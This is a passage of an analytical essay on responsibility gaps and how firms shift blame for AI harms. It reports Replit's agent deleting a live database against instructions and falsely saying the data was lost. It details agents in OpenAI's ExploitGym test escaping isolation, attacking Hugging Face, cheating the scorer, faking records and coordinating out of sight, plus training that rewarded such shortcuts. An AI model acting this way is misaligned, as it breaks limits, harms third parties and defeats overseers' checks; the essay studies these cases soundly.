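Gong (2025) tries to close the responsibility gap even when nobody has been careless, by assigning responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. The toy company meets both conditions, since it chose to let the robot alter its own walk and expected to make money from it. Gong claims that in theory every responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

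The proposal is a sensible way to decide who should bear the cost. It is less convincing about blame, because expecting a profit does not make a careful manufacturer negligent. The second condition also seems to excuse some people too easily. Health officials who send a cancer-detecting program to a remote district may expect no personal benefit, but they should still have to explain why they chose it.

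Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. In their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think philosophers should worry instead about a "control gap", which arises when people build a machine that does not keep its risks at a morally acceptable level.

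This change of subject is useful because engineers can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But it is a weaker objection to Matthias than it seems, because he agrees that some accidents are nobody's fault. He says that when a remotely operated vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, we blame no one and society shares the cost. He and his critics disagree mostly about whether we should be troubled when such cases become common. I would be troubled if they were common among products sold for profit, but that is a reason to demand safer products, and it doesn't show that someone is to blame for each injury.

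Two papers from 2025 treat the dispute as partly a confusion. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes to split it into epistemic gaps, which concern knowledge, and misalignments of control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. Both may be right about philosophers, but a company that says "nobody could have known" is making a claim about a particular product, and we can check that claim without first agreeing on a theory of responsibility.

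### Answering without being at fault

Another way to resist Matthias is to separate answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident. Kiener thinks he is still answerable for it, simply because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

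He supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and fail to do it, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver can no longer avoid the accident, so the next best thing is to face the child's parents, explain what happened, and assure them that he took care. A driver who shrugged and called it bad luck would treat them with contempt.

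In the case of a self-driving lorry, this means that too many people are responsible rather than too few. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, the designers of the driver's display, and the users. Any of them who helped to cause the accident and had a duty to guard against it owes the family an answer.

David Shoemaker, who argued with Smith about the killer's mother, rejects the starting point. He holds that the careful lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. But Kiener's view, unlike Matthias's, explains why it would be outrageous for the toy company to refuse to speak to the parents even if it had done everything right.

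A faultless person's answer can be very short. Kiener suggests that the driver might say he did his best and failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. But a company with something to hide would say the same thing. We are assuming that everyone already knows the driver was careful, but the parents usually have no way of knowing whether the company was, so it has to give them evidence as well as assurance.

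Letting people take responsibility voluntarily doesn't help much either. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) attributes this suggestion to several writers, who want designers, or the supervisors of military systems, to accept responsibility for whatever their machines do. A commander who promises in advance to answer for a weapon gives everyone a person to question, and perhaps a reason to expect more care. But such a promise is most useful when someone would otherwise avoid the question, and those people are the least likely to make it. A company also deserves no credit for generosity when it accepts a responsibility it already had.

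### The retribution gap

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that even if the law made companies pay for all harm done by their robots, a gap would remain, because people who suffer harm also want to see a guilty person punished. Compensation is easier to arrange. The law can make one party pay for what another did, or pay without proof of fault, and governments can set up insurance funds.

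According to this argument, people look for a culprit when something causes harm. As robots take over more work, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish them or their makers. But such punishment is just only if the target deserves it, and robots lack the mental capacities to deserve punishment. If the robots are autonomous enough, their makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it, and any remaining blame is spread thinly across large teams. The desire to punish therefore has no appropriate target.

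Danaher admits that a strict believer in deserved punishment could deny that this is a gap, since no guilty person is going free. He worries about how people will behave. They may seize on a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that cannot find anyone to convict. Manufacturers might even design robots to attract blame. In experiments he cites, people held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human or explained what they were doing, so a company could do this by making its robot humanlike and uncommunicative.

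In two experiments by Lima and colleagues, each with 200 participants, people read descriptions adapted from real bail cases and blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task. They assigned the duty to do the task properly much more to the humans, but expected both to justify their decisions. If the finding holds outside such surveys, people looking for a culprit may blame the machine more readily than Danaher expects, which would make the scapegoating he fears more likely.

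One way to fill the gap would be to treat executives like military commanders, who can be held responsible for the crimes of their troops. Danaher sees the appeal, since executives who knew they could be held responsible would be more careful. But he also cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for atrocities by soldiers with whom he had allegedly lost contact. Punishing an executive on that basis could be equally unjust. It might also discourage useful inventions, and it would be hard to apply to software that scattered volunteers wrote together.

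*Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines such a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that our intuitions demand. The gap could therefore also disappear if those intuitions are mistaken. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against Danaher in this way, trying to discredit the retributive intuitions. Even if its philosophical argument succeeds, it is unlikely to stop a grieving family from being angry, and Danaher's predictions are about what angry people will do.

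Danaher reserves punishment for intention, recklessness and gross negligence, and explicitly leaves out ordinary negligence. This matters for agency laundering because a company that was only a bit careless could fall into the retribution gap, since no one there deserves prison, and still have a great deal to explain. It would be convenient for the company, but mistaken, to conclude that if no one should go to jail, no one has to answer for the harm.

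### Telling a real gap from a pretended one

If both sides of this debate are partly right, we need a way to tell when "the system did something that nobody could have predicted" is an honest answer. The replies to Matthias suggest asking what the organisation could have found out, what it chose, and whether it explains those choices.

As Rubel and colleagues pointed out about Facebook, what a company could have found out is different from what it knew. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by not testing its products. The question should also be about a kind of harm rather than an exact event, for the reason shown by the toy example. Outsiders often cannot see a company's test results, but they can ask whether similar systems had already failed in similar ways and how long it took the public to discover the problem after release. A quick repair is weaker evidence,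 because some faults that are easy to fix are hard to foresee.

An organisation chooses the training data, the instructions it gives the system, what the system can access, how much to test it, and when to release it, however unpredictable the system is. An organisation that gave a system wide powers because it could not predict it very well should have an especially good explanation for that choice.

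The last question is about honesty. An organisation that did badly on the first two questions could admit it, and it would then be at fault but not laundering agency. A gap is pretended when the organisation could have found out about the danger, or chose to accept it, and cites the system's unpredictability instead of explaining that choice. A gap is real when reasonable inquiry would not have revealed this kind of danger, the organisation's choices were defensible given what anyone could have known, and it is willing to show both.

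So a real gap is only a gap in blame. The careful toy company still owes the parents an account, as Kiener would insist, and it is entitled to say that nobody was at fault because its account is a good one. The test leaves room for disagreement about how much testing is reasonable, but that is at least the right thing to disagree about.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X from its own account. It failed in public several times in 2025, and xAI explained the failures in different ways.

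In May Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each question. The machine had therefore not acted on its own, but blaming an unnamed person had a similar effect, because it distanced the company from the outcome. xAI could have known that this might happen, because in February one of its senior engineers had blamed an employee for adding an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

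The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the bot around the clock. These measures address how one person could change what Grok told millions of people. But the company did not say who had made the change or why, so the public could not judge whether "unauthorised" was a fair description.

Grok behaved worse in July, when it praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Musk first wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please, which made the episode sound as if users had exploited a weakness in the bot's character. A few days later xAI apologised and said that an update to the code around the model, active for 16 hours, had made the bot liable to echo extremist posts. The company published the instructions it blamed, which told Grok, among other things, not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect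 the tone of the post it was answering.

xAI could easily have foreseen trouble from telling a bot to match the tone of whatever people write on X. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of launch, after users taught it to post racist abuse. So there was no real responsibility gap here, and to its credit xAI did not claim one in its longer statement. xAI explained what had happened in more detail than most companies do, but said much less about why anyone had wanted those instructions or why no test had caught their effect. It also said that the update was separate from the underlying language model, which discouraged people from asking what the model had learned that made it respond to the instructions this way.

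The closest thing to a real gap came in the same month, when xAI released a new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. Nobody appears to have written such a rule, and the behaviour could surprise an honest developer. But users found it within days by asking ordinary questions about politics, which xAI could have asked before the release.

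### Grok's apologies

In late 2025 and early 2026, users used Grok to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. After Grok posted one such image of two young girls, a user asked it to write a heartfelt apology, and it produced one in the first person. Several news organisations reported that Grok had apologised, or had admitted to lapses in its safeguards, much as they would have reported a statement from xAI.

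Grok wrote the apology because a user told it to. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, it wrote that too. Neither text committed xAI to anything, as Keshet's argument about language models would lead us to expect. Journalists who asked xAI for comment received an automatic reply accusing the traditional media of lying.

The case is clear under this test. People had been using image software to undress women for years, so xAI could have known what some users would do with a bot that edited other people's photographs on request. It chose to offer the feature and let the results appear in public. Musk responded mainly by warning that users who made illegal images would face consequences, and in mid-January X restricted the editing of pictures of real people. The warning was fair, but neither it nor the restriction explained why xAI had released the feature without the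 restriction.

Whether xAI laundered its agency through the apology is less clear. It did not write the apology or claim it as its own, and the misattribution came largely from reporters who treated a chatbot's output as an official statement. Still, xAI had built a bot that speaks on X as if it were a person, and did little to correct the impression when the bot's words stood in for a company statement.

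### Replit's deleted database

Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software for customers, had a better excuse available than xAI did. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then produced messages saying that it had panicked and that he could not get the data back, although the data turned out to be recoverable.

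Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit could have simply blamed the agent, since it had disobeyed a clear instruction and many people were repeating the line about panicking. Masad said instead that Replit had begun to separate the databases customers experiment with from the ones their businesses depend on, and was working on easier recovery and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

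Saying that the deletion should not have been possible addresses what Replit had allowed its agent to access. Replit controlled that access, however unpredictable the agent was. xAI's longer July statement also partly addressed what xAI controlled, but Masad's response came sooner and did not begin by describing how the agent tended to behave.

Masad's account also left out why Replit had sold an agent that could write to a customer's live database before it had separated experimental data from live data, which is ordinary practice in software. He told Lemkin what the company would change, which is what a customer most wants to hear, and Replit needed customers like Lemkin to keep trusting its agent. The women and children in Grok's images were not xAI's customers and had much less power to make the company answer them.

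## How calling a system a mere tool can hide where a harm began

After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company announced repairs that limited what the agent could reach and made damage easier for customers to undo. None of them dealt with why the agent had deleted anything after Lemkin told it to make no more changes. Whatever led the agent to ignore him was presumably still there afterwards, and other customers were using the same agent.

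Repairs of this kind will seem complete to a company that thinks of its AI system as a tool. That is a weakness of the mere-tool view, but the view has serious defenders, who hold it largely because they want to stop people from blaming machines.

### The case for calling it a tool

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argued that nobody should describe robots as persons or hold them legally or morally responsible for what they do. She reasoned that we own robots completely and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how they acquire their intelligence. She thinks that when individuals or institutions treat robots as human, they dehumanise real people and make worse decisions about who gets resources and who bears responsibility.

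She has also given a practical reason. Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?*, a summary of a radio discussion with her, reports her warning that designers would escape liability for what their machines did, creating a moral hazard in which people take more risks because someone else will pay for them. She added that an unpredictable robot is incompatible with a safe product. This is a good answer to the maker of Matthias's galloping toy dog, who should not have been selling the toy if its behavior came as a surprise.

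In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson denies that we could discover whether a machine is an agent. Societies build both their machines and their ethical systems, so we have to decide what place AI should have. She thinks we should decide not to build any AI to which we would have obligations. Her view is a reply to the objection that agency is a question of fact and doesn't depend on what would be convenient for the courts.

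In a 2017 paper, Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of technology, and Mario Verdicchio wrote that what computers and their programs do "is in the control of the humans that design them." They also described "sociotechnical blindness", in which people come to believe that AI systems got to be the way they are without anyone's intervention. The reporters who wrote that Grok had apologised arguably showed this blindness, since for a while their coverage left out the people who had built the chatbot.

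Schmitz and Bryson add that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. An official who thinks that AI must be opaque may buy a system that keeps no usable records, because he sees no point in asking for a better one. They call an arrangement that lets responsibility disappear an "ethics sink" and insist that it results from decisions about the design of both the technology and the institution that uses it.

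### Handing over decisions without noticing

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, quote Johnson and Verdicchio's sentence about control to disagree with it. They accept that people remain responsible for what AI systems do, but deny that developers fully control the behaviour of a system that learns. They use the word "agency" to draw attention to this limit on control.

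In their sense, a system has more agency the more it can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world without a person in between, acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. They do not mean consciousness or moral agency. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but it does only what was intended within the factory, so they call it autonomous but not an agent.

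Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and decides what to include. With a more agentic system, she names the topic and gets the review. She no longer chooses the papers, and may not be able to. Chan and colleagues argue that if we rule out from the start that machines can have agency, we will not be able to tell when we are "giving up our agency to them." A researcher who is certain that a tool cannot select anything will probably assume that she is still choosing the papers.

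Chan and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of people's trust in robots during emergencies, which found that people would follow a robot into further danger. In their view, people did this because they credited the robot's behaviour to designers they assumed were capable and responsible. Trusting the designers in this way is sensible with a fire door or an exit sign, but less sensible with a machine that is choosing the route.

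Chan and colleagues also distinguish the problem from bugs. A bug is a mistake in carrying out what somebody intended, whereas an agentic system can do harm while working much as its developers built it to. Recognising this does not excuse anyone. Similarly, an employer who hires negligently is liable for harm that the employee does, even though it was the employee who acted.

Bryson and Chan seem to disagree less than their language suggests. The mere-tool view claims both that we can explain whatever an AI system does by looking at the people who made or used it, and that we should hold those people responsible for it. Bryson's arguments about moral hazard support the second claim. Chan and colleagues accept that claim but argue against the first. One can consistently hold that a company must answer for everything its model does and that much of what the model does will make no sense until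 someone finds out what it learned.

Bryson allows for this when she says that we determine a robot's behaviour indirectly, through the way it acquires its intelligence. But "determine" can mislead, because a company that chooses how a model learns has helped to determine what it learns without necessarily knowing what that is.

The word "just" causes a similar problem. A set of principles for robotics describes robots as "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott agrees that robots are tools but objects that calling them *just* tools is a much stronger claim, because it denies that they could sensibly belong to any other category, such as companions. A rule about who should be responsible for a robot does not depend on the stronger claim.

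### How the source of a harm disappears

We usually think of a tool as having a fixed purpose. Schmitz and Bryson, borrowing from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, add that a tool gets its meaning from the person who applies it to a problem, and they concede that general-purpose AI systems fit this description badly. (They think that the choice between "tool" and "moral subject" is a false one. They would rather compare AI systems to the structure and procedures of a bureaucracy, which shape what officials do and have no moral status themselves.)

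When a tool with a fixed purpose produces a bad result, we suspect whoever used it or set it up. So an investigator who thinks of an AI system as such a tool will look at the instructions, the permissions and the settings. She will usually find something to change, because almost any accident has a setting that would have prevented it. Once she changes that setting, that accident stops happening and the case looks solved.

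The hiring model had learned to rank people low if they had gaps in their work history. Suppose the bank notices that its shortlists contain hardly any parents returning to work. Because it thinks of the model as a tool, it sends the recruiter on a course and requires her to add two such applicants to every list. The lists improve, and everyone concludes that the recruiter was the problem. But the model still ranks these applicants low, and so does every copy the software firm has sold to other employers, who don't know there is anything to correct.

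A model's learned dispositions can spread more widely and last longer than a person's failings. A prejudiced recruiter works in one office at a time and takes her prejudice with her when she leaves, but a model's tendencies are present wherever anyone runs it. They may also carry over to the next model if the developer trains that model on text the first one produced.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

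In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to capture a piece of hidden data, the "flag". To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

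On 8 July some of the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran commands through 41 of the server programs that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July.

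OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

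The trouble started with tasks that nobody could do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks, the weakness does not let an attacker in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would check how they had got the flag. So they spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI had not actually set up any such check, so the agents could have just handed in the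 flags.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, but did not have time to check the results carefully. An agent could have several motives, and by this count 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. OpenAI's report gives a slightly different account, in which the agents were trying to steal solutions. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers will stop an agent that is hunting for them, but it will not help if a model has learned to deceive its examiner.

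The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One said so, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering, and the third complied. Such misgivings rarely made much difference. The investigators found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that did.

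Many agents had written, before or during the attack, that attacking was not part of their task. This contradicts an earlier, more reassuring account in Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the AI had not known it was hacking and "was just completing a task". Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may have been right about that, since at least one agent held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

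The message counts are fairly reliable, but the findings about motives are less so. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

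What it means for an agent to have "recognised" something is also unclear, since the evidence is text that the model generated before it acted. Keshet would say that this text does not guide what the model does, but it still shows that information about the limits of the task was available to the system, and that it usually went ahead anyway.

### A rogue agent, or a badly isolated test

Many people described the event as a case of AI going rogue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called it a "rogue AI incident", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot". In this account, hundreds of agents had a limited task, understood the limits, and organised themselves to get around them without being asked. They had been instructed to use only the specified weakness and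 told that they would fail if they did anything else.

This description draws our attention to what the agents did. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some wrecked their own chances of passing in order to get information for the others. Behaviour this widespread is hard to attribute to a single unlucky setting, and it suggests that the agents would have looked for another way out if one had been closed.

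Calling the agents "rogue" leaves out nearly everything that OpenAI did. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, removed their filters, and decided how long they could run. The word also implies that the models had broken away from their training, when their training may have led them to act as they did.

One can describe the same event without mentioning the agents' reasons. OpenAI (2026) first announced it as a "security incident during model evaluation". In this account, a company tested a hazardous product and failed to contain it. The company had given the agents a shared internal service that could be made to carry messages and reach the internet, and it had missed or misjudged a series of warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the event this way.

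The alarms are the most damaging part. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and an internal team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. They advised that the test could continue. OpenAI now says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Blaming a rogue agent hides what people saw and decided.

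If we treat the agents as something that leaked, like water through a hole, we will not ask why they were looking for a way out or where they learned to do so.

### What the models had learned

The most important finding in OpenAI's report came from reviewing the research model's training, in which the model attempted tasks and received a reward for success. As training went on, the model cheated more often and more often probed the surrounding computer systems for things it was not supposed to use.

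One training task required an agent to publish a post on a practice website and make the post show a particular time. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent explored the machine it was running on, gained full control of it, and changed the time that way. It received a reward from the training process. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it, and also received a reward. Each reward made the model a little more likely to do the same kind of thing again.

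The message board had a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool for passing messages. It believes they generalised from this and began improvising ways to communicate when the tool was not available. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the other agent was not meant to have, rose sharply.

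So the model already had this disposition before the test. Nobody had written a rule that the model should look for a way out when it got stuck, but OpenAI's training had repeatedly rewarded it for doing so. An agent that attacked Hugging Face because its task was impossible was acting consistently with what it had learned.

This fits poorly with the same report's claim that the incident was an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. Several of those events had been getting more common for weeks, though the full combination may well have been rare.

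The week before the attack shows how a repair can fix a software flaw without changing the agents' disposition to exploit such flaws. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of the shared internal service. They took it offline, closed the gap the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. Replacing the service also erased the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had found a different gap and set up a new board.

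The responders may just have been following the usual routine after a security breach, rather than acting on a philosophical view about tools. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages. A stronger barrier might also have protected Hugging Face, whatever the model had learned. Still, the responders fixed the opening without changing the model's tendency to look for openings, which is the pattern the mere-tool view encourages.

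But there is also evidence that a model's settings matter. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than a hundred in some trials. These experiments were preliminary, however, and OpenAI had the most to gain from the result. The protection also lasts only as long as everyone who runs the model keeps those settings in place.

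OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says both that the models were operating "under reduced safeguards" and that their actions were "misaligned" with their assigned tasks. OpenAI's repairs address both problems. It is tightening the isolation of its research systems, changing how it rewards models, and setting thresholds for stepping in when a training run goes wrong. It also plans to check models that it never releases but uses to teach other models. Without such checks, the research model's habits could spread to products that customers use.

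### Quiggin's reply

The economist John Quiggin thinks that talk of rogue agents is a way of dodging responsibility. He was responding to alarm in Australia over an "AI agent" that breached the computer security of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In an essay on Crooked Timber, first published in The Guardian, he compares the breach with recent failures at the telephone companies Telstra and Optus, which left many Australians unable to call the emergency number. Everybody blamed the companies for those failures, not the computers.

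He points out that in the 1960s "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse, and people took some time to see that the fault lay in bad data or badly written programs. He wants us to learn the same lesson about agents. If somebody asks a chatbot to find Australian medicine statistics and it ends up breaching Medicare's site, he argues, the responsibility "does not lie with a piece of code." Either the person who typed the request or the company that produced the code made a mistake, and one or both should be held accountable.

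Quiggin is right that the code is not responsible, and Chan and colleagues would agree. He is less convincing when he moves from who should pay to who made a mistake. A person who asks for medicine statistics has made no identifiable mistake. Suspecting her first makes sense only if we assume that a program does roughly what its user tells it to, and in his example it did not.

His argument also depends on a view about how these systems behave. He calls it naive to constrain agents with "guardrails", because the point of giving a program a task is that it should get around obstacles, and it will treat the guardrails as obstacles too. This fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but it also attributes to the program a kind of disposition that nobody attributes to a telephone exchange.

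Quiggin thinks it is impossible to inspect the hundreds of billions of numbers in a large model and work out why it did something, so he would take away the abilities that make agents dangerous, such as logging in to websites with passwords or making payments. That is prudent if he is right that we cannot find the cause. But OpenAI learned a good deal about the cause without reading the numbers. It compared what its models wrote and did at different stages of training, and saw which habits grew and which of them earned a reward. This fell well short of a full explanation, but it showed that closing gaps would not be enough.

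### Looking for defects

A better defence of the mere-tool view is that engineers look for hidden defects in tools all the time. When part of an aircraft breaks, investigators check more than whether the pilot misused it. They examine the metal under a microscope, trace the crack to a fault in the casting, and tell airlines to replace every part from the same batch. We could compare training to the casting and a model's other copies to the rest of the batch. Someone who insists that an AI system is only a tool could then still discover everything that OpenAI discovered.

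This seems to be correct, and it shows that people can hold the mere-tool view without overlooking a learned disposition. OpenAI did not have to decide that its models were moral agents before it examined what it had rewarded them for. Bryson's version of the view expressly includes how a machine acquires its intelligence, so anyone who holds it should examine that process. People go wrong when they hear "it's only a tool" and assume the system is like a hammer, which learns nothing.

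Still, the trait that caused trouble at OpenAI differs from a crack in a machine part. We know what the part is for, and a crack never helps it do that, but this trait was close to one the company wanted. OpenAI values models that keep working on hard problems for a long time, and it acknowledges in its report that people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts. This makes it difficult during training to separate the wanted behavior from the unwanted, so an engineer looking for a malfunction might have found a model that was working unusually well.

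Unlike a crack under a microscope, an AI system may also interfere with its own inspection. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but the output came from somewhere else. The fakes were small, obvious attempts to fool the automatic scorer, with little sign of any attempt to fool people. But anyone inspecting such a system has to allow for the possibility of interference. That means treating the system as something that pursues a goal over time by means nobody specified, which is more or less what Chan and colleagues mean by an agent.

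So the defence works by broadening the idea of a tool until it covers most of what the critics wanted to say. This is probably a minor problem for engineers at the company that trained the model, because they know what they are looking for. It is a bigger problem for a hospital or bank that buys access to the model. The buyer has no training records to examine, so if the supplier says the model is a tool, the buyer can do little more than check its own settings and staff.

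Outside investigators are not much better placed. METR had already argued that independent researchers should trace such incidents to their root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this would include asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. But the terms that METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI in July excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed from their published report some details of how it had trained the research model. An air accident investigator can take a broken part to a laboratory that the manufacturer does not run, but nobody outside OpenAI has yet been able to examine what its models learned with the same independence.

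## How blame moves to users, operators, contractors and victims

After an accident with an AI system, a hospital will find its nurses' conduct the easiest thing to examine and often the easiest to criticise. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names people in this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system's reputation.

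Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from well-known accidents, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In normal flight, the plane's computers overrode any command that would make it stall, which happens when a plane flies too slowly with its wings at too steep an angle. Two of the three pilots were fairly young and had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where a pilot's job is mainly to watch the systems.

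Ice blocked the tubes that measure the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so control passed to the pilots, and the protection against stalling switched off. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane began to stall. At that height, a pilot can recover by pointing the nose down. But neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

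The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

The French investigators blamed a combination of frozen tubes, confusing feedback, poor training and the crew's responses. American news outlets put the pilots in their headlines. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

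Elish acknowledges that the pilots had enough information and time to save the plane. She objects that their mistakes drew attention away from everyone else's, including those of the people who designed the controls and the regulators who approved the arrangement.

### Why the nearest person absorbs the blame

Aviation rules partly explain this. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and the autopilot on Flight 447 met this standard. The rules did not count its failure to work well with a startled human as a malfunction, which left the pilot as the only component that could have malfunctioned. American aviation law also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and that rule has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over more of the flying.

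The job itself also makes failure more likely. Pilots who rarely fly by hand lose the skill, and their attention drifts when they have little to do. Engineers have known for decades that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Yet designers keep giving operators this task because they consider the machine safer than a person in normal operation but less safe once something goes wrong.

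News coverage also shifts blame to operators. Reporters have to explain an accident within days, when they know what the operator did but not why the system behaved as it did. They nearly always use "human error" to mean the operator's error, although designers and managers make errors too.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down just before the crash. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might file charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported in preliminary findings that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was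 driving. The car would probably have stopped in time if that braking had been on.

The safety driver bore some responsibility, since her job was to watch the road and she may have been streaming a television programme. But Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking and relied on her attention instead. When Elish wrote, the driver was the one who might face a manslaughter charge.

This seems to conflict with the earlier observation that people tracing responsibility often stop at the computer. Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, helps to explain the difference. In the mid-1980s this computerised machine for treating cancer gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation. If the technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose while its screen indicated that it had not. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Nearly two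 years passed before the accidents became public, and by then investigators had traced them to the software. The New York Times called the cause a "Computer Mistake".

People seem to blame the operator if she visibly could have stepped in, and the computer if she could not. In both cases they stop looking for who is responsible too soon. The technicians escaped blame, but "computer mistake" still left out the programmers and executives who had put the machine on the market.

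The handful of famous accidents Elish chose, and the headlines she quotes about them, show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. She also says she is describing public perceptions rather than legal liability. Still, her cases suggest that it is fair to blame an operator only if the operator had accurate information, enough time, the authority to act, and a task that an ordinary trained person could do.

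### The misuse defence

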